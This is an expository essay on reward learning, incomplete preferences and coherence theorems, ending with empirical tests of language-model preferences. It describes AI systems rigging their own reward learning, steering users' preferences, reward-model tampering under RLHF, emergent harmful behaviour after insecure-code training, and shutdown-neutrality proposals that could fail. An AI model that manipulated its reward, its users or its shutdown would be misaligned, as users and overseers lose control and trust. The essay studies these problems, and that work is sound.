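One can work out all these scores by hand. The experiment also shows that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, finds the same policies without anyone teaching the agent to manipulate its learning.

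### Throwing a game of chess

Unriggable learning prevents a system from sacrificing reward with certainty, but it doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a system that is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the system plays white and gets a reward function that gives 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the system plays black and gets the opposite reward function. Before the toss, the system can switch the two reward functions without switching sides. The learning is unriggable because each reward function has an expected weight of 1/2 whether or not the system switches them. The system still switches them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

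Suppose the system wins half the games it tries to win and can lose any game on purpose. Switching then raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1. But the two reward functions always add up to 1, and the system averages 0.5 on each with or without the switch, so neither component gains anything.

This is possible because the martingale condition fixes only the average weights. It doesn't prevent the system from arranging for each reward function to have its full weight exactly when it is easy to satisfy.

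Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, given enough possible worlds, every unriggable process leads to the same behavior as some uninfluenceable one. But the equivalent process may learn about very odd reward functions. In the example of the child with independent parents, one such function is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. A system can therefore pass the formal test by learning facts about goals that nobody had in mind.

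### A coherent system that fails its components

In one sense, all these systems maximize expected utility. U(h) is a fixed number for each history h, so the systems satisfy the four axioms over lotteries between histories, and they stick to their plans. The learning process determines U before the system has chosen a policy, so U is not an empty function like the one Shah constructed from a policy.

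But U is not a utility function over ordinary outcomes. In the first case on the grid, if the standard agent couldn't ask anyone, it would still take the money and score 4.9. With the mother's answer on record, the same money scores 9.5 despite the longer walk. The agent would therefore pay a fee worth up to 4.6 to hear an answer it already knows, and end up with the same money less the fee. This is a sure loss by the third standard, though not as measured by U. A hidden variable can't justify the detour either, because the detour leaves the agent worse off whichever of the two reward functions is right.

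Armstrong and colleagues note that U alone doesn't show whether the learning was riggable. Someone who really wanted a mother's blessing before going into banking could have this same utility function, and nothing would be wrong with it. The detour is a mistake only because U was supposed to serve two reward functions that place no value on a blessing. Testing a system's choices for consistency would not reveal the mistake.

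### What the system would have learned

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent is told to maximize the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can rig this by writing one itself. Suppose it is instead told to maximize the reward function that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on. Writing in the envelope then achieves nothing, because it provides no evidence about what would have been written in that case.

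To apply this generally, a designer picks a default policy and asks which reward function the learning process would have selected if the system had followed it. In each possible world, the probability of a reward function R is

P(R | world) = Σ P(h | default policy, world)·w_R(h)

where w_R(h) is the weight that the original process gives R after the history h. The system then treats the selected reward function as a fact to discover, whatever it actually does. On the grid, the default is to walk east to the mother, which is why the counterfactual agent takes her answer as correct.

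The designer's choice of default therefore largely determines the outcome. If the default were to walk west, the father would decide, and in the first case the agent would go for the stethoscope. The remedy also requires the system to estimate what people would have said in a situation that never happened, and someone has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can change while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want uninfluenceable learning must therefore decide a great deal in advance and give up some of their ability to correct mistakes later.

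Another, purely algebraic fix adds a compensating reward function after each action so that the expected mixture stays the same. But the resulting reward function can give one component a negative weight, so that the system works against that component.

Both remedies deal only with how the system selects a reward function. A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a system that is certain from the start that it should maximize its teacher's smiles. Its learning is unriggable because the weights never change, but it still has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

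### People whose preferences change

The parents' answers were fixed, but real people can change their minds under a system's influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories but will start wanting more if it shows him one. The first has a value of −100 under his present preferences, and each later one has a value of 100 under his new ones. A system that judges each step by Bob's preferences at the time will change those preferences if it has more than two steps, even though it is never mistaken about what he wants.

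The counterfactual remedy is to judge each step by the preferences Bob would have had without the system. This prevents the conversion if Bob would have kept his original preferences, but it fails in another of their examples. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. Without the system, he would keep the ambition but not act on it, so under this remedy the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

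Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious. The most cautious allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have, which for Bob leaves only doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline policy. This allows some influence, but someone still has to choose the baseline, and the right one depends on the person's culture and stage of life.

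The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that current training methods may reward language models for manipulating users. In one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to score well on that reward model. Since the language model usually writes the responses, it influences the reward model that developers later use to train it.

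Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated this with a small model trained to write better responses when it used the word "AI". Another model compared its responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred response contained the word in 41 per cent of the pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.1 per cent. Human judges showed a similar pattern. The reward model trained on these choices scored the response with the word higher in 77 per cent of pairs with otherwise similar content. After reinforcement learning, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19 per cent to nearly 100.

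The skewed reward model explains only part of that rise. The word also became more common when Hahm and colleagues selected responses using outside reward models that scored it slightly lower, because the better responses still contained it. To isolate the effect of the skewed reward, they used it to train two models that didn't link the word with quality. The share rose from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. Unlike the child, who chose which parent to ask, none of these models chose its responses to change the reward function. It is not yet known whether ordinary training produces such links between quality and unwanted content.

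## A committee in which every member has a veto

Instead of adding up its components' utilities, a system can give each component a veto, so that it exchanges what it has for something else only if no component objects. Such a system has no weights, so it can't profit from shifting them. Nobody can lead it into a sure loss, but in general no utility function describes its choices. When its components disagree about two options, the system has no preference between them, because nothing determines how much of one component's gain makes up for another's loss.

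### Pizza by unanimous vote

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee of two that chooses pizza toppings. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for one with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, because either swap would leave one member worse off.

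The committee's preferences are incomplete, because it would keep whichever option it has even if offered a penny to swap, whereas an indifferent agent would take the penny and make either swap.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give an example with more toppings and themselves, John and David, as the members.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
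| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about whether anchovy is better than either. If a utility function treated each missing preference as a tie, it would give anchovy the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then also be tied, although the committee would pay to swap mushroom for pepperoni. Letting the utilities depend on a fixed hidden variable doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises whatever its value. The committee therefore fails the first two of the three standards from the first section.

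The committee meets the third condition because it accepts a swap only if every member expects to be at least as well off afterward, so the swaps can't add up to a certain loss.

Wentworth also argues the converse, that if there are finitely many options and an agent's preferences contain no cycles, some committee with vetoes has exactly those preferences. Mathematicians call the smallest possible size of such a committee the order dimension of the preferences. It is two in both pizza examples.

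### A set of utility functions

The same idea works for lotteries. If U is the set of the members' utility functions, the group finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when

EU_u(L) ≥ EU_u(M) for every u in U

These preferences are transitive and satisfy independence, because mixing both lotteries with a third one shrinks every member's gain or loss by the same factor. The only axiom they violate is completeness. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, conversely, an agent who satisfies the other axioms, with a suitable version of continuity, has preferences of this form for some set of utility functions.

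Their theorem takes the probabilities as given. Nau (*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, 2006) lets the members disagree about the probabilities too. Each member is now a function v(s, c), the expected utility of getting consequence c in state s. If the member has ordinary beliefs and tastes, v(s, c) is the probability of the state times the utility of the consequence.

Nau shows that when preferences can be incomplete and tastes can vary between states, the preferences correspond to a convex set of such functions, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages to a committee doesn't change its decisions, because a swap that benefits every member also raises every weighted average. So a committee with vetoes accepts a swap exactly when the utility mixture of its components would accept it at every possible set of weights.

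But when beliefs differ, many of these averages, like the one in the duel, can't be split into one probability function and one utility function. Nau finds that adding the standard rule against such preferences guarantees only that at least one function in the set can be split. Describing the preferences using only functions that can be split requires a stronger rule. Adding completeness as well reduces the set to a single function, which can be split.

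### What the coherence theorems prove

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* presents a common view in discussions of AI that an agent whose behavior fits no consistent ranking must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would leave it better off. Proponents usually cite several well-known theorems.

| Theorem | Assumes | Concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Complete preferences over lotteries, plus the other three axioms | The agent maximizes expected utility |
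| Savage | Complete preferences over acts with uncertain results, plus further axioms | The agent maximizes expected utility, with probabilities derived from its preferences |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent that bets at its own odds | If the odds violate the probability axioms, or the agent doesn't update by Bayes' rule, a bookmaker can guarantee it a loss |
| Complete class theorem | A complete ranking of results in each state | An undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities of the states |

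The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that none of these supports the common view. The first two theorems don't involve losses. The Dutch book theorems do, but they restrict only beliefs, and the pizza committee's beliefs can meet those restrictions. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes a complete ranking of results, which the committee lacks. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but they depend on further assumptions about how the agent chooses. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to an agent whose preferences have gaps.

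Some readers replied that the missing theorem follows easily from the complete class theorem. *Let's look for coherence theorems* tests this claim by stating a precise version, in which any strategy in a multi-turn game is dominated unless it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

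This version is false. Suppose someone has secretly chosen a whole number. A player can decline to play, or name a number and lose if it matches the secret one and win otherwise. Declining isn't dominated, because any number the player names might be the secret one. But no expected-utility maximizer would decline. The numbers' probabilities add up to 1, so some must be tiny. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, the player can name a number with less than a one in two million chance of matching, and expect to gain.

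The counterexample needs infinitely many numbers. The post says the claim holds for games with only one turn, and leaves open whether it holds when the number of turns has a fixed limit. The example doesn't involve incomplete preferences, since the player ranks winning above declining and declining above losing. In a comment on the post, a reader objects that it seems wrong to turn down every bet merely because it could lose, however good the odds. On this view, a strategy can be undominated and still be poor.

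*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), also by Wentworth and Lorell, proves a narrower claim about an agent that cares only about its final state, in a world without chance. If the agent can reach every state at every step but always stays where it is, its policy can be optimal only if all states are equally valuable. Otherwise, it would do better to move whenever it started in a worse state. The restriction to final states rules out Shah's construction, which rewards the agent at each step for whatever it does.

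The theorem counts against a committee that never changes what it has, but not against every committee whose members have vetoes. Suppose John and David can get mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy pizza at any time. They swap mushroom for pepperoni, but keep pepperoni or anchovy. This is optimal if mushroom has utility 0 and the other two have utility 1.

### A money pump for completeness

Gustafsson also discusses a money-pump argument for completeness that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. In the pizza example, let A be a pepperoni pizza, A+ the same pizza with a dollar, and B an anchovy pizza. A dollar isn't enough to change either member's mind about the toppings, so the group prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and A or between B and A+.

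Suppose the group has A+, and a trader offers to swap it for B and then to swap B for A. If the group tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, it accepts both swaps a quarter of the time and ends up with the same pizza and a dollar less. But it could refuse either swap without going against its preferences, whereas the academic with the three contracts preferred each new contract to the last.

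The veto rule blocks the pump at the first step, because David would accept the anchovy but John wouldn't. Thornley suggests a different rule, which is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. A group that has given up A+ for B would then refuse to swap B for A. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it has none between A and B. If the group plans ahead and its strict preferences are transitive, it will never reach a point where every option is worse than one it has already turned down.

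Gustafsson replies that, once A+ is gone, the group has no reason to rule out A, because nothing still available is better and what the group could have had earlier shouldn't matter. He classes Thornley's rule as a form of resolute choice, and argues that avoiding the pump can't be the whole case for it, because completing one's preferences also avoids the pump. Thornley is asking how advanced AI systems will behave, not what rationality requires, but Gustafsson doesn't see why looking only at the future would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

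Thornley's rule is less demanding than the resolute choice in the spinner example, where the mixture had to act against its preferences at the time. But it requires memory, so it fails if the system forgets the first offer before the second. The veto rule compares each offer only with what the group has now, so it is safe even without memory.

### Missing a sure gain

The veto rule has a different weakness. Suppose the group starts with A, and the trader offers to swap A for B and then B for A+. John vetoes the first swap, so the group keeps A, although both members prefer A+. Thornley and Petersen call this a single-sweetening case. The last rule in the table rejects any plan whose result is worse than another available plan's.

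| Rule | Starts with A+, offered B, then A | Starts with A, offered B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Veto at each step | Keeps A+ | Keeps A |
| Coin toss when there is no preference | A+ half the time, B or A a quarter each | A half the time, B or A+ a quarter each |
| Reject plans with worse results | A+ or B | A+ or B |

In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares (2023) reconstructs a debate about whether competent agents would pass up such gains. Wentworth's interest in vetoes came from financial markets, where no trader gives wealth away voluntarily. The trades a market accepts therefore depend on who owns what, as well as on prices.

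In the dialogue, one offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would break even. She could then give him one pepper, leaving each of them a pepper better off. Soares argues that clever traders would find a way to do this.

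Alice and Bob might not need to pay each other. Suppose they are equally likely to be offered a deal that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or a deal that does the reverse. If they agree in advance to accept whichever comes, each expects to gain almost $500,000. Wentworth concedes that this changed his mind somewhat, but notes that a pancreas and a thalamus won't make side deals over energy. He still thinks many real systems are good at avoiding losses without being good at taking gains.

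### Contracts that remove vetoes

Wentworth changes his position in *Why Not Subagents?*, where he and Lorell argue that members with vetoes have a reason to sign contracts that complete the group's preferences. For example, John could agree not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy if David agrees not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. The group then ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. After both changes, the pizza is worth 1 more to each member than the original mushroom pizza.

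The contract may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose that over a year a waiter offers them anchovy on four evenings when they have mushroom, and pepperoni on twelve evenings when they have anchovy. David gains 2 on four evenings and loses 1 on twelve, for a total of −4. John loses 1 on four evenings and gains 2 on twelve, for a total of 20.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. John always gives up his veto, but David gives up his with probability 1/3, decided by a random draw at the start. On average, four mushroom pizzas become anchovy and four anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same. Each member expects to gain 4.

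They argue that this works whenever a group prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. Some choice of probabilities in the contract keeps the third option as frequent as before while moving the group from the worse option to the better one. If there is no such trio, the options fall into ranked classes with no preferences within a class, and numbering the classes in order gives a utility function. They conclude that a group whose strategy isn't dominated must be a utility maximizer. This covers only rankings of definite states such as pizzas, so it doesn't show that the group maximizes expected utility over lotteries.

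A random contract also secures the gain only some of the time. Suppose the waiter offers both changes on the same evening. The group gets from mushroom to pepperoni only if David has given up his veto, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it stops at anchovy, which John likes less than mushroom. The argument still holds, because it needs only some contract that is better than the vetoes, and the members can look for an even better one. For example, David could promise to accept pepperoni whenever anchovy has replaced mushroom that evening.

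Wentworth and Lorell mention other difficulties. Their members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they vote on a swap, which could make sense if a designer or a training process sets up the group in advance. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find terms that suit both, although they might be able to bet on the disagreement instead, as Alice and Bob did over the cake. Bargaining can also break down.

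### Planning without complete preferences

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley objects that the argument covers only a "myopic veto rule", under which the group rejects any offer that some member ranks below what the group has now. That rule leads to dominated strategies in single-sweetening cases, but an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to follow it.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formally defends this reply. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks a plan that is acceptable now and that wasn't worse, at an earlier stage, than another plan that is acceptable now. Petersen proves that an agent whose preferences contain no cycles can use this rule without accepting sure losses or passing up sure gains. The result covers decisions under uncertainty if the agent reasons backwards from the last choice. In both cases in the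 table, the agent ends up with A+ or B.

Gustafsson's objection applies here too, because the rule depends on earlier options. But the result shows that taking every sure gain doesn't require complete preferences.

Wentworth responds in the comments that the agent seems to complete its preferences at the start, because once it picks a plan, it acts like an agent with complete preferences that favor that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. One choice also doesn't determine the next, so an agent that picks B from A, A+ and B today may pick A+ from the same three options tomorrow.

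If the group can randomize among plans, any undominated plan maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities, by Critch and Russell's lemma. Within a single problem, the group therefore behaves like a utility mixture, as Wentworth suspects. But it may act as if it had different weights in the next problem, and then no single utility function describes its choices in both problems.

Surprises can partly fill the gaps in the group's preferences. Suppose the group gives up A+ for B and is then unexpectedly offered A in exchange for B. It has to refuse, as if it preferred B to A. But Petersen shows that if the options divide into classes, with everything comparable within a class and nothing comparable across classes, the agent can always choose freely between at least as many options as there are classes. Here, A+ and B are the best in their classes, so the choice between them stays open.

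The dispute matters to Thornley because he wants to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems that don't resist being shut down. An agent with no preference between an early and a late shutdown, even when one comes with a small bonus, has less reason to spend resources on changing when it is shut down. Wentworth worries that an agent following Petersen's rule would settle on early or late shutdown at the start and then stop anyone from changing it. Petersen agrees that the rule alone doesn't prevent this, and relies on other requirements in Thornley's proposal to prevent it.

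### What weights would add

Giving John and David weights fills the gaps without a contract. If David's weight is w and John's is 1 − w, the weighted sums are 2 − w for mushroom, 3 − w for pepperoni and 1 + 2w for anchovy.

| David's weight | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| Above 2/3 | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom |

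Pepperoni beats mushroom in every row, and the committee has no other preference among the three. The contract without the lot gives the ranking in the middle row.

If John and David are two hypotheses about whose tastes a system should serve, the posterior weights determine the row, and no bargaining is needed. The weights needn't be exact. If the evidence shows only that David's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, the ranking is complete. If it shows only that his weight is between 0.2 and 0.5, pepperoni is still best, but mushroom and anchovy can't be ranked against each other.

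Evidence against a component does not weaken its veto unless it reduces the component's posterior weight to zero. A component with a weight of one in a million can block a swap as easily as one with a weight of 0.9. Adding a component can create new gaps in the mixture's preferences but never fill one, so a mixture of thousands of simulated authors would hardly ever accept a swap.

On the other hand, weighted sums, unlike vetoes, require the components' utilities to be on a common scale. In the dialogue, Soares accepts that utility functions alone can't settle the terms of a deal, and suggests using what each member considers fair. Unlike people who bargain, hypotheses can't be asked what they consider fair, so a mixture of them needs another way to set the scale before its posterior weights can fill the gaps in its preferences.

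## What tests of language models show

The mixture model of language models took shape between 2021 and 2023. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2021) asked why a network can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without further training. In their account, each training document has a single hidden theme, and predicting the next word well requires inferring that theme from the words so far. The examples in a prompt serve as evidence about the theme. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous Janus, applied a similar idea to characters. It compared the network to the laws of physics and the characters to things governed by those laws, so that any goals belong to the characters.

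*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person picks an object at the start, but a chatbot that claims to have picked one may not have. Its answers rule out objects, and when the player gives up, it names one that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. The travel assistant likewise drew no component but produced conversations that looked as if it had.

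### Predictions that drift

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the Bayesian account on data whose order doesn't matter, such as patients' results in a drug trial. Given the results of the first 50 patients, a Bayesian model must give the 51st and the 100th the same chance of recovery. In general, after n results, it must satisfy

P(result n+1 = z | first n results) = P(result n+k = z | first n results)

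for every k. The model can also make up results for patients 51 to 99 before predicting patient 100. That prediction will vary from run to run, but its average over many runs must equal the prediction for patient 51. This is a martingale property, like the one that the weights have in unriggable learning.

Falck and colleagues found violations in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models, in some settings across three artificial tasks. In one example, the predictions held steady over short runs of made-up data but drifted over longer ones. The researchers concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

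But a mixture of authors doesn't have to pass this test. Suppose a network predicts coin tosses typed by someone who is trying to look random and so repeats the last result only 40 per cent of the time. After a head, the next result is a head with probability 0.4, and the one after that with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. These probabilities differ, so the network fails the test even though it describes the typist perfectly. The drift is therefore evidence against a mixture whose components all ignore order, but not against mixtures in general. The drift is still an error if someone uses the model to fill in missing patients.

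In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had a model answer the same question many times in one conversation and recorded its exact probability for each option at every step. With Llama-3.1-8B on a commonsense question, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. Starting a conversation with five answers taken from separate conversations removed most of the shift. Fine-tuning the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones also reduced the shift, in both Llama and OLMo-3-7B.

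The probabilities can level off at values that differ from the model's original answers. On the commonsense benchmark, Llama was right 78 per cent of the time when asked once in the usual way. The probabilities it settled on after repeated answering were right only 50 per cent of the time, or 78 per cent with the five starting answers. The instruction to keep answering evidently changed the model's answers. Both models are small, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

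*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It treats the start of the output as a prior belief and the end as a posterior. Nobody should be able to predict which way a Bayesian's beliefs will move. If the reasoning regularly strengthens whatever view it began with, the model is not just responding to evidence.

### What further training does to the mixture

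Developers train a network further before releasing it as an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this training mostly selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant, from those the network has already learned to simulate. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, the models unexpectedly also began to express a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Bayes' rule gives a simple explanation. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model is a mixture of a malicious coder with weight 0.01 and a helpful one with weight 0.99, and that they insert a security hole into ordinary code with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005. One such example raises the malicious coder's weight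 to about 0.5. If the user has asked for insecure code, both coders would supply it, so the weights do not change.

Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. In GPT-4o, a pattern of activity that controls much of this harmful behavior also appears when the network processes quotations from morally questionable characters.

On a strict version of this view, further training is nothing but Bayesian updating on the training examples. Marks and colleagues think that is somewhat too strong. The mathematics of preference training gives one reason to agree. A common method rewards high-scoring responses and penalizes the network for moving away from its original probabilities. If r(y) is the score of response y and β sets the size of the penalty, the best compromise is

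new P(y) ∝ old P(y)·e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the cautious financial writer recommends a savings account with probability 0.8 and an index fund with probability 0.2, while the bold one recommends a single share with probability 0.8 and the index fund with probability 0.2. Any mixture of the two recommends the fund with probability 0.2. An equal mixture recommends the account, the fund and the share with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the score multiplies the fund's probability by six relative to the others, these become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which no mixture of the two writers could produce. A smaller penalty would bring the system closer to recommending the fund every time, as a maximizer of the score would.

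A mixture model can describe the trained system again if it includes a third writer who likes index funds. But with enough imaginary writers, a mixture model can fit any behavior, much as Shah's construction gives a utility function for any policy.

A coin-flip experiment shows a different kind of departure. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, and cut the message off just before the result. Heads meant a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. It favored its preferred outcome across 50 variants of the test, while the base model it was trained from typically stayed near 50 per cent.

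The missing word was part of the user's message, so a good text predictor had no reason to favor heads. The result also doesn't fit a single maximizer, whose probabilities shouldn't depend on its preferences, unless writing "heads" counts as an action that brings about the preferred task. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle whether the network has aims apart from those of its characters.

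Some failures don't look like the behavior of any character. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it was, answered that it wasn't, and then corrected itself. A component drawn once and kept for the conversation shouldn't contradict itself like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to play a consistent Assistant and failed, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if every lapse can be explained this way, it is hard to say what would refute the model.

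They also consider an assistant that developers reward for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch characters whenever a user lost interest. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement although none of its characters did, and the weights on those characters would depend on the reward instead of the evidence.

### Forced choices and a fitted utility function

*Utility Engineering* (2025) was the largest early study of whether language models have coherent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, took independent samples, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

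They then fitted a random-utility model, in which each outcome's utility comes from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The model chooses x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the better outcome wins 76 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge with scale. For the largest models, the chance that three sampled preferences formed a cycle was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if each preference were decided by a coin toss. This limits how much the components of a mixture can differ. If 90 per cent of the weight were on components with one ranking and 10 per cent on components with the reverse, three answers from separate conversations would form a cycle 9 per cent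 of the time. A rate below 1 per cent suggests that, for most sets of three outcomes, nearly all the weight is on components that rank them the same way.

The fitted model draws new utilities for every comparison, so it is itself a kind of mixture, and its means describe an average. It therefore doesn't show that there is only one agent.

The same problem affects their test of expected utility. They asked models to compare outcomes with lotteries, and checked whether a lottery's fitted utility matched the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Some lotteries had stated probabilities, and others depended on uncertain events, such as an election, whose chances the model had to judge itself. For both kinds, the gap between the fitted utility and the average was smaller in larger models. But a system that draws a different expected-utility maximizer for every question would pass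 this test as easily as a single maximizer. Each maximizer values a lottery at the weighted average of its prizes' utilities, so the mean utilities across maximizers obey the same formula.

Choices over time are just as ambiguous. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums up to 60 months later, a hyperbolic curve fitted its choices closely and constant discounting fitted them poorly. A mixture of patient and impatient components would produce such a curve, but so would Sozou's single agent with an unknown hazard rate, or a model that copied human impatience.

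Answering a multiple-choice question is also different from acting to bring something about. Mazeika and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the two ways of asking give similar answers, which was not guaranteed. Even if a language model can only be made to act by asking it what to do, its actions have consequences when it runs software or spends money. Maximizing utility there would mean choosing the actions that the same utility function requires across quite different tasks.

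### Making one option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim about scale on newer models. They used seven versions of each statement they took from Mazeika and colleagues' list, ranked from least to most attractive, with the original in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people revised some, and GPT-5.5 checked the ranking, which left 100 sets. They compared each version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and put each statement first half the time.

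If a model prefers the fifth version of a statement to the fourth, the fifth should win at least as often against any given rival. Ajayi and colleagues counted how often a model's win rate never fell across all seven versions. Their main results for five models were:

| Model | Picks the better version directly, no reasoning | Win rate never falls, no reasoning | Win rate never falls, with reasoning |
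|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 98.6% | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Across all 16 set-ups, the win rate never fell in an average of 59.5 per cent of cases. Larger models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models a great deal but made GLM-4.5 worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

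The measure is strict, because a curve fails if it dips even slightly at any of its six steps. If the steps were independent, an average of 59.5 per cent would mean that about 92 per cent of individual steps went the right way. The measure is also lenient in one way, because a model that always picked the same side would have a flat curve and pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score in the study, but its curves were notably flat, and 58 per cent of its comparisons showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any model.

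Even so, the falls in win rate are a problem for a mixture as well as for a single agent. If every component ranks the fifth version above the fourth, any component that picks the fourth over some rival must also pick the fifth over that rival. The win rate against that rival therefore can't fall from the fourth version to the fifth, whatever the weights, whether answers are sampled or decided by majority vote.

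A mixture could escape if its components disagreed about the versions, but the design makes such disagreement hard to detect. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' temperature to 0, so each model gave its most likely answer instead of sampling. The better version could then win a direct comparison with 99 per cent of the weight or with 51 per cent. If its share was closer to 51, the model might have cyclic preferences for the same reason as Jim's adviser. Repeating the test with sampled answers would show how the weight was divided.

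Another explanation is that the wording changes the weights. Ajayi and colleagues similarly suggest that each comparison may trigger a different response to its framing. They note that the failures cluster by topic. Without reasoning, the average score was 38 per cent for statements about personal freedom, 40 per cent for religion and 68 per cent for life and species. They argue that noise would be spread evenly across topics, and that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text.

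The clustering of failures by topic is suggestive, but a single noisy agent could also produce it. Random errors reverse close choices more often than clear ones, so topics with many close choices would show more failures.

### Mood, role and wording

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether several families of models satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering violated the axioms less often. They also studied one small model, Qwen-3-4B, more closely. Its choices between a sure sum and a gamble changed sharply where the two had the same expected value, so it behaved almost like a maximizer of expected money.

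A prompt that assigned the model an emotion changed this. When prompted with fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When prompted with anger, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure sum. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so the prompts mostly changed its preferences, rather than how consistent they were.

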